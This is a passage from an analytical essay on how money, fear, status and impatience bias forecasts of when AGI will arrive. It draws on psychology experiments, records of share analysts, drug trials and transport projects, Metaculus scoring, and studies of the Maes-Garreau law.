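The competitions are probably the closest experimental match for a company spokesman or a paid critic. Unlike the debaters, though, forecasters usually choose their side. Someone who already believes what they argue can't shift as far towards it, though they may become more certain. Debaters also want to win, and winning gives them status among other debaters, so the experiment can't separate the wish to persuade from the wish for status.

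### Fear

People might also avoid recognising bad news. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this by showing 60 people in Amsterdam a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and asking whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. The researchers set each participant's shock at a strength that person rated between 7 and 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10.

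The participants' answers had no effect on whether they received a shock, and they could earn money for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw. They correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns and 68.6% of the threatening ones. The researchers kept changing which tilt was threatening, so the gap can't be explained by one tilt being easier to see. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest.

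Engelmann and colleagues then replaced the shocks with losses of money in three online experiments, with 1,054 participants in total. Participants were less accurate on threatening patterns than on harmless ones, by about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones.

These gaps make the bias look about twice as large as it is. Someone who leans towards the harmless answer will do worse on threatening patterns and better on harmless ones, so the difference in accuracy counts the bias twice. If half the patterns were threatening, people with these average scores would report a threat about 46% of the time, rather than 50%.

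A fifth experiment, with another 600 people, compared fear with hope. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a particular pattern appeared, while the others gained 50p whenever a particular pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Those who faced losses were about 14 points worse at identifying the patterns that cost them money. Those who could gain money showed the opposite bias and were about 5 points better at identifying the patterns that paid nothing.

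Hedging may explain part of this reversal, because people who reported that there was no gain could still earn the accuracy bonus if they missed out on the 50p. Still, the prospect of losing money produced much more wishful thinking than the prospect of gaining the same amount. A forecaster who sees ageing as a loss to prevent might therefore be more biased about a cure than one who sees extra years as a gain, although an experiment with only 50p at stake is weak evidence for this.

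Higher rewards for accuracy did little to reduce the bias. Engelmann and colleagues varied the reward by a factor of up to 200. With higher rewards, people took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less biased. In the fourth, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which gave them time to count. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Among those who sometimes counted, the higher reward reduced the bias.

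Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people deceive themselves as far as the evidence allows, much as Kunda thought. This contradicts Brunnermeier and Parker's model, which assumes that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the harm of being wrong. Paying people to be accurate helps only when it leads them to gather better evidence.

This weakens the argument that a laboratory head's timeline can be trusted because a mistake would be expensive. Someone deciding how many data centres to build has a good reason to test the next AI system carefully, which may well reduce wishful thinking about what it can do. But more effort may do little to settle whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2050, so in that respect a long-range forecast is more like judging a pattern that flashes past than counting dots.

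### Death

Electric shocks and small losses are poor substitutes for the prospect of dying. Uri Lifshin, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues have come closer to it by studying how reminders of death relate to people's support for extending life indefinitely. Their work draws on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by defending beliefs that give their lives lasting meaning.

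One of the core experiments in terror management theory found that reminders of death increased people's preference for someone who praised their country over someone who criticised it. When several laboratories repeated the experiment in a project called Many Labs 4, they failed to reproduce this effect. That is a reason to be cautious about any result that relies on similar reminders, though it doesn't refute the work on life extension, which measured something else.

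Even if reminders of death reliably affected support for life extension, that would be weak evidence that they affect timelines, because people can badly want a cure for ageing and still expect it to arrive a century too late for them. To test whether fear of death shortens timelines, an experimenter would need to remind some people of death and then ask everyone for the probability of a cure by certain dates.

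Evidence from real illness is suggestive but harder to interpret. Engelmann and colleagues cite research by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, who found that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, were optimistic about their chances before testing and reluctant to take the test. Nobody assigned the risk at random, so their optimism may not have come from a wish to feel less anxious. The research does show that people can stay optimistic about a deadly threat even when a test could tell them the truth.

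### Unwelcome forecasts about AI

A few experiments have examined views of AI directly. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Utah, tested whether people resist the idea of rapid technological progress when they dislike its consequences. Meikle recruited people in the United States through an online platform, paid them between 10 and 30 cents for the relevant studies, and asked them to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 7.

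In one study, 802 people chose whether humans or computers were more intelligent, by how much, and how fast computers were improving. The experimenter then told them what their answers implied about the next 50 years. For example, someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year would learn that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans after 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

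People were slightly less willing to accept the result for humans, rating it 4.29 on average, compared with 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among those who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the ratings were 4.31 and 4.89. Wounded pride could explain this. But Meikle acknowledges that some people may not accept that human, animal and computer intelligence belong on one scale, and may find the comparison harder to accept for humans than for chimpanzees.

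Another study gave 639 people four predictions, one of which was that computers and robots would be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some people read only the prediction. Others also read that this would give humans the freedom to pursue their passions, or that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement across the four predictions was 4.16 with no stated consequence, 4.15 with a good one and 3.66 with a bad one.

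The difference suggests wishful thinking, but it could also come from doubts about the consequences, because people rated each prediction and its consequence together. Someone might accept that all cars will drive themselves by 2040 but reject the added claim that the law will then forbid humans to drive. An extra claim makes a statement less likely to be true, yet the good consequences didn't reduce agreement. They may have seemed to follow from the predictions, or people may have liked them enough to overlook the extra claim. A cleaner test would describe the consequences first and then ask only about the date.

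A further study of 909 people has the same problem. On average, participants rated a future in which machines help with essentially all jobs and create prosperity 4.09, and one in which machines replace people and create poverty 3.48. Meikle expected that disliking the consequences would make people even worse at accepting fast growth, but found no significant effect.

The thesis provides stronger evidence for a bias unrelated to stakes. When Meikle asked people to estimate, without calculating, what $1 would become if it doubled every year for 20 years, 92% answered below the correct figure of about $1 million. If people think about computing power in the same way, they could expect AGI too late even if they had no wish to delay it.

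Yet Meikle's participants gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, earlier than the 2045 median in a previous survey of experts. The two groups answered several years apart, so AI progress in between may have affected the comparison.

### How the effects compare

The experiments used different tasks and measured different things, so their results don't rank the motives by strength.

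| Stake | Experiment | Effect on beliefs or answers | Higher reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a high or low price | Mayraz | £452 gap on a £12,000 range, in the direction of the stake | Didn't reduce the bias |
| Same roles, possibly without real money | Huseynov and colleagues | $427 gap on a $15,500 range, in the opposite direction | Not tested |
| Electric shock | Engelmann and colleagues | About 4 points less accurate on threatening patterns | No significant effect |
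| Loss of money | Engelmann and colleagues | About 4 to 17 points less accurate on threatening patterns | Helped some people who counted dots |
| Winning a debate | Schwardmann and colleagues | Beliefs moved towards the assigned side, by less than in the laboratory | Didn't remove the bias |
| Unwelcome effects of AI | Meikle | About 0.25 to 0.6 points lower on a 7-point scale | No reward |

Standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary, allow a rough comparison of these results. Mayraz's farmers and bakers differed by about 0.27 standard deviations, and the differences in Meikle's three studies ranged from about 0.16 to 0.39. These effects are small to moderate by the usual standards of psychology, though Meikle's figures partly reflect differences in what people were rating.

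Only Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment compared hope and fear directly, using the same task and the same money. Fear had the stronger effect. None of the experiments offered people status for an early or late forecast while holding everything else constant. The evidence on status is therefore weaker than the evidence on money, even though status may matter more to forecasters who have built a reputation on their timelines.

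Earlier evidence for wishful thinking is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues report that a 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, which combined the results of many experiments, found that desire influenced people's predictions but not their confidence or the probabilities they gave. Among later experiments on hoped-for gains, they cite one by Alexander Coutts that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and one by Kai Barron that found no bias in how people responded to news about their chances of winning money.

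People's predictions can differ from their probability estimates because a prediction requires them to choose "yes" or "no". Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 can give either answer with equal justification, and may pick the one they prefer without changing their mind about the odds. A critic who saw only the answer would overestimate how much desire had influenced the belief.

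Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers also asked participants how confident they were and rewarded them for answering truthfully. On average, participants put the chance that they had just seen a threatening pattern at 48.57%, when the true rate was 50%. This is evidence that fear can affect the probabilities people report and not just their guesses, but the shift was less than 1.5 percentage points. A bias of that size would hardly matter in a debate where informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

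### From an hour to a career

The laboratory results could understate the bias in AGI forecasts because those forecasts are so uncertain. Mayraz's model of wishful thinking implies that bias grows with the square of the uncertainty. If one forecaster's standard deviation for the date is twice another's and their stakes are the same, the first forecaster's bias should be four times as large. His data fitted this pattern slightly better than a constant bias, but 12 price charts are weak evidence that it holds when the uncertainty spans several decades.

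Forecasters also have years to build an argument. They choose what to read, whom to work with and which criticisms to answer, while laboratory participants have to look at whatever the experimenter shows them. Babcock and colleagues found that people who read just one case were more biased if they knew their role beforehand. A career spent reading in one role could have a larger effect, though it also offers more chances to find evidence that is hard to explain away.

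Repetition alone had no consistent effect on the bias in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. The bias more than halved between the first and second halves of the shock experiment, though chance could explain the fall. It grew in one of the three experiments with money and showed no clear change in the other two. Participants didn't learn after each trial whether they had been right, so their position resembled that of someone forecasting AGI. But even the shock experiment, which had the most trials at 216 per person, can't show how the bias changes over 20 years.

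A larger stake won't necessarily produce a proportionally larger bias. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, participants reported more anxiety, but the gap in accuracy grew by only about 2.7 points, which could have been chance. We therefore can't reliably estimate the bias of a founder with $17 billion at stake by scaling up the bias of a student with £12 at stake. The founder's bias might be only a little larger, or the sums in these experiments may have been too small to show how people behave when their whole fortune depends on a belief.

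Most people also showed some wishful thinking, but others consistently leaned towards the threatening answer. Engelmann and colleagues found that people's biases in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their biases in the other half, so each person's bias was fairly stable. Two founders with identical shareholdings could therefore have quite different biases, and one might even expect AGI later than the evidence suggests.

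## Records of paid and ranked forecasters outside AI

Share analysts, drug companies and transport planners can have a stake in their forecasts for decades, whereas laboratory participants have one for about an hour. Researchers have scored many of these real-world forecasts against what happened. The stakes were not randomly assigned, as they were in the experiments, but the records show how people behave when their jobs and reputations depend on what they predict.

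### Analysts and their bank's clients

When a company first offers its shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter sets the price and sells them. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and it has a reason to keep the company happy because it hopes to handle the company's next share sale. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, report that analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. They also quote a Morgan Stanley memo, published by the Wall Street Journal in 1992, that described a policy of avoiding "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

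Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They compared 112 "buy" recommendations by the lead underwriter's analysts with 102 by analysts at other firms. Over the next year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3% worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, while those that other analysts recommended did 13.1% better. After allowing for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Because share prices vary so much, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 points.

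The underwriter's analysts had one advantage over their rivals, because their bank had examined the company closely before selling its shares. Their recommendations still did worse than their rivals', which suggests that this advantage mattered less than their stake. Lack of skill alone doesn't explain the result, because at 12 of the 14 largest banks, analysts' recommendations did better for companies that other banks had underwritten than for their own bank's clients. The head of an AI laboratory also knows things that outsiders don't, but this record is a reason not to assume that inside knowledge will outweigh a stake.

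The timing also looks suspicious. Shares fell by an average of 1.6% relative to similar companies in the 30 trading days before the underwriter's analysts recommended them, but rose by 4.1% before other analysts did. Underwriters may have been trying to support the price, although an analyst who sincerely thought a share was worth $18 would also consider it a bargain at $14.

The analysts could have been sincere for another reason. Companies may choose the bank whose analysts think most highly of them, in which case those analysts would be unusually optimistic before they had anything to gain. Michaely and Womack couldn't rule this out with their share data, so they described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was better. Twenty-three chose a conflict of interest, including ten of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are more persuasive because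 they reflected badly on their own industry, but a small poll can't establish what the analysts believed.

Investors in AI may make a similar choice. If they prefer the founder with the most hopeful forecast, people with unusually short timelines will tend to run the best-funded laboratories.

### Optimism and promotion

Employers can also make a profession more optimistic by choosing whom to promote. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They didn't know what the analysts earned, so they looked at who moved to or from the ten most prestigious firms, where pay was much higher.

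In the study, analysts counted as optimistic if their forecasts of company profits were often higher than the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same companies. In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up to one of the top ten firms. Among the most optimistic tenth, about 5.3% moved up, after allowing for how accurate they had been. Among the most accurate tenth, about 3.9% did.

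Accuracy did more to protect analysts who were already at the top. About 7.8% of them moved down in a typical year, compared with about 12.6% among the least accurate tenth. Extreme optimism reduced the risk to about 4.5%. Extreme pessimism had no clear effect in either direction, so the firms seem to have rewarded optimists more than they punished pessimists.

Hong and Kubik think firms wanted analysts who could promote shares and so bring in trading commissions and underwriting business. They also point out that an optimistic report has to be convincing, which takes some skill. Part of the apparent reward for optimism could therefore be a reward for persuasiveness.

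Accuracy seems to have mattered less during the share boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly risk of moving down by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by only about 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Optimism may have helped analysts more over the same period, although chance could explain that change. Poor accuracy also seemed to matter less for analysts who covered more of their own firm's underwriting clients.

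If AI companies and investors behave in the same way, people who forecast AI have the least to gain from being accurate during a boom. Even if nobody exaggerates, an industry that promotes optimists will eventually have them in most of its senior jobs, and journalists will ask them for forecasts.

### Sincere optimism or strategy

An analyst's optimism could be sincere or deliberate, and one forecast can't show which. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, distinguished the two by comparing analysts' recommendations on whether to buy a company's shares with their forecasts of its profits. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both.

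A strategic analyst has a reason to treat stock recommendations and profit forecasts differently. An enthusiastic recommendation encourages small investors to buy, but a company's managers may prefer a modest profit forecast because they look good if they beat it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore treat an overly positive recommendation combined with a less optimistic profit forecast as a sign of strategic distortion. They found that such distortion was common and varied with signs that the analyst's interests conflicted with investors'.

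The method works better for a large group than for one person. An analyst might honestly expect a company to have a bad year and then recover, which would justify a low profit forecast and a "buy" recommendation. Such expectations don't easily explain why the combination would be more common among analysts with a conflict of interest.

Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who made contradictory statements about companies were somewhat less accurate about those companies, but were more likely to stay at the same firm or avoid demotion the following year.

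Some analysts also seem to change their forecasts to please a possible future employer. *Career concerns of banking analysts* studies people who forecast the profits of banks, some of which might one day hire them. For these possible employers, the analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, which would make it easier for the bank to beat expectations. The same analysts didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them, so general optimism can't explain the pattern. Analysts whose forecasts for possible employers were more biased were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

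This pattern may explain how optimism could help analysts in Hong and Kubik's data even though managers prefer forecasts they can beat. Hong and Kubik used forecasts from the first half of the year, when an optimistic forecast can help promote a share and the analyst has time to lower it later.

In 2003, regulators tried to reduce conflicts of interest through the Global Settlement, which required large American banks to separate research from underwriting. Analysts' bias towards possible employers became stronger afterwards, perhaps because they had more reason to think about their next job.

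Forecasters can also have a stake in keeping their access to information. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts biased their profit forecasts to gain better access to managers' information. They found similar results whether or not the analyst's firm did investment banking. A journalist or independent researcher who owns no shares in an AI laboratory may still depend on it for interviews or early access to its systems, which gives them a reason to avoid forecasts that would annoy it.

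Applied to AI, the two-tongues test would compare what a founder tells different audiences. For example, if a founder told investors that AI will soon do most office work but told a worried trade union that few jobs are at risk, the contradiction would be evidence of strategy.

### Funding for drugs and railways

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies comparing trials by source of funding. Industry-funded trials were about 27% more likely than other trials to report that the treatment worked, and about 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers couldn't explain the difference by the usual signs of a badly run trial, such as a failure to conceal who received which treatment.

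Such a gap can arise without fraud. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, publish only its successful trials, or fund trials of drugs that were already likely to work. The Cochrane review also found that the conclusions of industry-funded trials were less likely to agree with their results. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this, because researchers have more freedom when they interpret a result than when they measure it. AI laboratories likewise choose which tests of their systems to run and publish, and they have even more freedom when they infer a date for AGI from test scores.

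Planners who want money for a railway or a bridge have a reason to underestimate its cost. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that many of the forecasters had lied. Honest mistakes should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and forecasters should improve with experience. But the errors nearly all went in one direction, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Sincere optimism could explain the direction, but they doubted that professionals would keep making the same hopeful mistake for so long. They also cited Martin Wachs's interviews with planners and engineers, who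 described having to revise forecasts that their superiors didn't like.

The main criticism of their data is that they measured each overrun from the budget at the time of the decision to build. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that a project's design can change a great deal after that decision, so a railway may cost more because it has gained two stations. Measuring from the later date when a builder signs a contract usually gives much smaller overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the projects were not a random sample.

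Flyvbjerg has defended using the earlier date because that is when politicians rely on the estimate. That makes it a good date for checking whether they had accurate information, but it is less helpful for showing that anyone lied, because an honest planner can also fail to foresee two extra stations. The evidence that early estimates are too low is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they are too low.

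An AI laboratory raising money for data centres is like a planner raising money for a railway. Both can get approval by making the goal seem cheap or close, and investors may find it hard to stop once they have spent billions. But the railway's final cost eventually shows how accurate the planner's forecast was, while someone raising money to build AGI can redefine the goal or say that it needs one more round of investment.

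### Attention and reputation

The records on status are better evidence of who makes unusual forecasts than of whether those forecasts are too high or too low. Laster and colleagues tested their model of publicity-seeking forecasters on two decades of predictions of American economic growth. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to attract clients, strayed furthest from the average prediction. Almost all the forecasters would have been more accurate if they had repeated the average.

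Owen Lamont reported in 2002 that economists in a yearly Business Week survey made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established. Younger economists may have stayed closer to the consensus because being wrong alone would have hurt their reputations more.

Share analysts seem to face the same pressure. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over forecasts that strayed from the consensus. The researchers also found that younger analysts made fewer bold forecasts than older ones, which fits Scharfstein and Stein's theory of herding.

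If this pattern carries over to AI, a graduate student may be more likely to repeat a supervisor's timeline than to publish a surprising one. A famous professor risks less by predicting AGI in 2028 or saying it won't arrive this century. The boldest forecasts, whether early or late, will then tend to come from people with established reputations, which will make the forecasts seem more credible than they are.

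Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and reported in 2005 that those whom the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. Fame may have made them overconfident, but journalists may also have preferred experts who told a simple story with few caveats. If journalists' preferences explain the result, attention wouldn't have changed anyone's forecast, but it would have given less accurate experts a larger audience.

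### The advantage of being right early

Even a forecaster with no preference about when AGI arrives may have reason to name an early date. Someone who predicts AGI by 2040 will be proved right in 2029 if it arrives that year, while a sceptic who predicts that it won't arrive by 2040 has to wait until then to be proved right. Anyone who would rather have praise or money soon will therefore care more about the outcomes in which AGI comes early.

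Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out how this affects a forecaster who would be honest if rewards came at a fixed time. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens before the deadline, and let *q* be the part of *p* in which it happens early. An early reward is worth 1 + *r* times as much to the forecaster as a later one. Under a standard scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error, the forecast that serves them best is

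*G* = (*p* + *qr*) / (1 + *qr*)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by the deadline, split evenly between early and late arrival. If an early reward is worth one and a half times a late one, the forecaster does best by forecasting 45%. The best forecast would be exactly 40% if the forecaster were perfectly patient or if AGI couldn't arrive early.

The same thing happens when people forecast a date. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive within 30 years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. Their honest median estimate is 15 years from now. If they discount future rewards by 5% a year and receive a score as soon as AGI arrives, Hoga and Lehmann's formula puts the best median to report at just under ten years, about five years sooner than the median they believe.

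Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and earn reputation points for accuracy. They examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions settled by August 2024. For 775, the answer would come at a set time, as with an election. For another 798, the event could happen at any time before a deadline, so "yes" could be confirmed early but "no" only at the deadline. They left most of the other questions out of the main analysis because the incentive was unclear or ran in the opposite direction.

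They then compared how each of 202 frequent forecasters did on the two kinds of question, so the result couldn't come from different people choosing different questions. They also adjusted for topic, because election questions usually have a set date and technology questions often don't.

Forecasters gave events that happened 70% of the time an average probability of about 70% if the date was set and about 79% if the events could happen early. For events that happened 30% of the time, the averages were 32.9% and 36.4%. For events that happened 10% of the time, the estimates imply a gap of only about one percentage point. The figures near the top of the scale are only approximate, because the straight line fitted to the data gives forecasts above 100% for very likely events.

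People may expect too much to change before a deadline whatever the reward, rather than because they are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low instead of too high on a small set of questions that asked whether something would not happen. This counts against a general habit of leaning towards "yes". But someone who overestimates change would also underestimate the chance that nothing happens, so the result doesn't show whether impatience is the cause.

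Most of the forecasts concerned events less than a year away, and only about 3% of the forecasts on events that could happen early were about AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to be larger over longer periods, because people discount distant rewards more. They couldn't test this properly, since most long-range questions on Metaculus had not yet been settled. They also think the bias may have been smaller than their theory allows because forecasters wanted to be honest or didn't know how the scoring works.

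Unlike the stakes of founders or sceptics, rewards given as soon as an event happens make nearly everyone's forecast earlier. Hoga and Lehmann recommend asking whether the event will have happened by a set date and giving no reward before then. A website can follow that advice, but the public will still praise someone as soon as a bold prediction comes true.

### Differences from AI forecasting

AI forecasters have many of the same stakes as the forecasters in these records, and some of those stakes are just as visible. Finding out who runs an AI laboratory is as easy as it was to find out which bank had underwritten a share. The two groups differ more in how soon and how often someone can check their forecasts.

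| Field | Similar stake in AI | What AGI forecasting lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share recommendations | Income from the company described | A market price that tests the advice within a year |
| Company profits | Promotion, or access to insiders | Yearly scores against rivals on the same question |
| Drug trials | Funding by whoever gains from the result | A measured outcome for a defined treatment |
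| Public works | Approval of a large investment | Hundreds of finished projects to compare |
| Economic growth | Publicity | A new result every year |
| Metaculus questions | Credit for being right early | Many settled questions with similar deadlines |

Frequent scoring seems to limit bias somewhat, since the least accurate analysts in Hong and Kubik's study were more likely to lose their places at top firms. The same stake could therefore produce a larger bias in forecasts of AGI, which are scored less often. But scoring didn't remove the bias in any of these fields, and forecasters can be rewarded for being right early only if someone eventually checks their forecasts.

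These records are better evidence about the direction of errors in AI forecasts than about their size, which doesn't carry over from other fields. A 28% cost overrun doesn't mean that a laboratory will take 28% longer than it promises to build AGI, because railways are a familiar technology and nobody has built an AGI. None of the records tests whether people who hope that a technology will save their lives expect it too soon.

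## Collections and surveys of AI predictions

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since at least 1950. Researchers have collected these predictions and surveyed the field for more. A collection can show whether many people's dates follow the pattern that a motive would produce, but not why any one person chose a date. The main collection ends in 2012 and the largest survey described below took place in 2023, so both are better evidence of how people forecast than of when human-level AI will arrive.

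### Survival

Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, traces his law to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, an idea called mind uploading. She gathered as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70. She presented the comparison in a talk in Austria in 1993. According to a later account by her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two years matched for every person.

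That would be a striking result, but nobody can check it, because Maes didn't write up her talk or keep her data. The passage Kelly quotes from Brooks also leaves out the number of people and how close the matches were.

With a researcher's help, Kelly then gathered his own sample of predictions about the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI changes the world beyond what anyone can imagine. Half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes if they lived to 100. Maes had assumed a lifespan of 70, and the higher limit makes the test much easier to pass, because a 40-year-old can name any year in the next six decades.

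From this, Kelly proposed the law that most predictions of welcome technologies fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it extended to other technologies. Kelly's law is weaker than Maes's claim. She reported that predicted dates clustered just before the predictor's old age, which is hard to explain without a motive. Kelly's law requires only that the date come before the predictor's death, so it would also cover a 25-year-old who expected AGI in 40 years for purely technical reasons. His sample barely supports even this weaker claim, because only half of its predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly also suggests that people struggle to picture the world after their own death and so place their predictions in the years they can imagine, an explanation that doesn't depend on fear.

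In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran a larger test using a database of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and for 55 they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Twelve of the 55 (22%) gave a date no more than five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

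Chance would produce about as many, since if the predicted dates were spread evenly over fifty years, any ten-year window in that period would contain about 20% of them, or 11 out of 55. The real dates weren't spread evenly, so this is only a rough benchmark. A better one would pair each date with the age of a randomly chosen predictor and count how often the two matched.

The test can rule out the pattern Maes described, but not a weaker one. Suppose a tenth of the predictors chose the year of their own death and everyone else's dates were spread evenly. About 28% of the dates, or 15 out of 55, would then fall near the predictor's death, and a sample this small could easily contain 12 instead. If a third had done this, the expected number would be about 26, and a count of 12 would be very unlikely.

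In a separate count, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. Keeping only one prediction per person left 37 that he could compare with an expected year of death. Six of these, or 16%, were within five years of it, according to Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions*. Seven of the 37 dates fell in the ten years before the expected death, five in the ten years after, and two in the year itself. If people had tended to predict that AI would arrive just before they died, far more dates should have fallen before death than after it.

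The law also implies that older people will predict shorter timelines. If a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old both expect to die at 80 and expect AI to arrive just in time to save them, the first will say that AI is 50 years away and the second will say ten. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the research group AI Impacts reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI in a later version of the same database. A perfect fit with the law would give a correlation close to −1, and no link would give zero.

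AI Impacts acknowledges that another effect could be masking the law. Older researchers might expect AI later because they remember earlier disappointments, which would offset any wish to see it sooner. The correlation would also not reveal a bias that was equally strong at every age. If everyone who feared death moved their predicted date forward by ten years, the young and the old would both be wrong, but the correlation would not change.

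AI Impacts also raises a more basic objection to these tests. Maes studied predictions of uploading, which would save people from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI could do a person's job without curing anyone. Someone who expects AI to defeat ageing soon afterwards has much the same motive as Maes's colleagues, but many of the people in the database may never have made that connection. The tests are therefore evidence against the law for human-level AI, but they don't show whether it holds for technologies expected to keep people alive.

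*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Maes's subject. It surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death by freezing or chemical treatment in the hope that future technology can revive them. Respondents estimated when someone would show that a frozen human could return to a long and healthy life. Only a minority saw an even chance of this within 25 years. Fifteen of the 19 who gave a date for an even chance put it no later than 2100, but 14 of 20 thought the chance wouldn't reach 90% until after 2100, if ever.

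The practitioners were more hopeful about whether revival would ever be possible. On average, they gave a 62% chance that whole brain emulation, or uploading, would one day be technically able to revive at least some of the people preserved by 2025. McKenzie and colleagues think there is good reason to expect practitioners to be more optimistic than scientists in general.

The respondents' late dates and high hopes are what one would expect from their stake. Maes's colleagues needed uploading to arrive before they died. Someone who plans to be preserved can wait for centuries, so whether revival is possible matters much more to them than whether it happens soon. The survey can't show that this stake caused the respondents' optimism, since people who thought revival impossible would be unlikely to have joined the field. McKenzie and colleagues mention this selection effect, along with the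 respondents' financial incentives. They add that researchers who depend on grants are unlikely to say that their field needs no more research. That incentive would favour predicting that the goal is achievable but still some way off.

### The twenty-year pattern

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory about status, which is that forecasters always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. According to this theory, they want a date close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong says the forecaster gets the credit now and has retired by the time AI fails to appear.

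In the database, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, only 13% would have fallen in that range. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

The way Armstrong prepared the data may have added to the cluster. To compare the predictions, he reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Someone who thought AI would arrive at some point in the next 40 years therefore counted as predicting it in 20. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" gave a range or a deadline, so the same phrase could be recorded as 15 years or 30.

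Non-experts, such as journalists and other writers, showed the same pattern. Thirteen of their 33 predictions, or 39%, gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. This is a problem for the theory, because a journalist who writes about AI once has no career in the field to protect. Journalists may have repeated what experts told them. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that experts and non-experts may reach their dates in psychologically similar ways, in which case the experts' knowledge adds little.

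The lack of a link with age is also evidence against the idea that forecasters choose dates that fall after they retire. If they did, older researchers would predict nearer dates, since a 60-year-old can be safely retired in ten years while a 30-year-old needs a date 35 or 40 years away. The finding doesn't rule out a simpler version of the theory, in which everyone says "twenty years" because it sounds exciting and audiences rarely remember who said it.

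If forecasters say "twenty years" out of habit, the predicted gap should stay the same as time passes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 were indeed spread out in much the same way. But honest forecasters can also keep naming the same gap. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still won't have arrived after 20 years is

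0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

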